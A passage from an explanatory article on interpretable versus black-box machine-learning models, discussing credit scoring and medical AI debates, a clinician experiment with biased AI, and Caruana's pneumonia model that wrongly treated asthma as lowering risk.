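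These firms gave the spread of generative AI and agents as their reason and did not mention failures of SHAP or LIME. Their argument is weaker for credit scoring, where a usable interpretable model often exists. A fair comparison for a lender is therefore between its complex model and the best interpretable one it can build, not an outdated scorecard. The two camps are closer on this than they seem, because Rudin's milder proposal, to report the accuracy of interpretable models, is much like Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' suggestion that developers should have to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one.

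### The same dispute in medicine

In a similar debate about medical AI, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that current methods can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient. A map of the important regions in a chest X-ray may highlight part of a lung without showing what the model found there, so the doctor has to guess. They compared AI to drugs such as paracetamol, which doctors prescribe because trials show that they work, although nobody fully understands how. They recommended testing models thoroughly instead of relying on explanations of individual decisions, but still thought explanations were useful for developing and auditing models.

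Others thought this went too far. Julia Amann and colleagues, in *To Explain or Not to Explain?* (2022), studied a system that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. They concluded that the value of an explanation depends on the setting, including who uses the system, what part it plays in the decision and how well its developers have tested it.

A randomized experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) supports some of Ghassemi's doubts. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients in written cases, sometimes with an AI's help. When the AI was deliberately biased, the clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations were image maps, so the result is only indirect evidence about SHAP and LIME.

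But testing can miss errors that a readable model reveals. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues published a study of models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Their additive model, which had the same form as GAMI-Net, ranked patients by risk slightly better than a random forest, scoring 0.857 against 0.846, where 1 is perfect. It also showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Patients with asthma had in fact died less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment had saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed such patients. Yet this mistake would have improved the model's score in a test on more records from the same hospitals. SHAP might have revealed the mistake in a boosted-tree model too, but in the additive model doctors could correct the asthma term directly and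 leave the rest unchanged.
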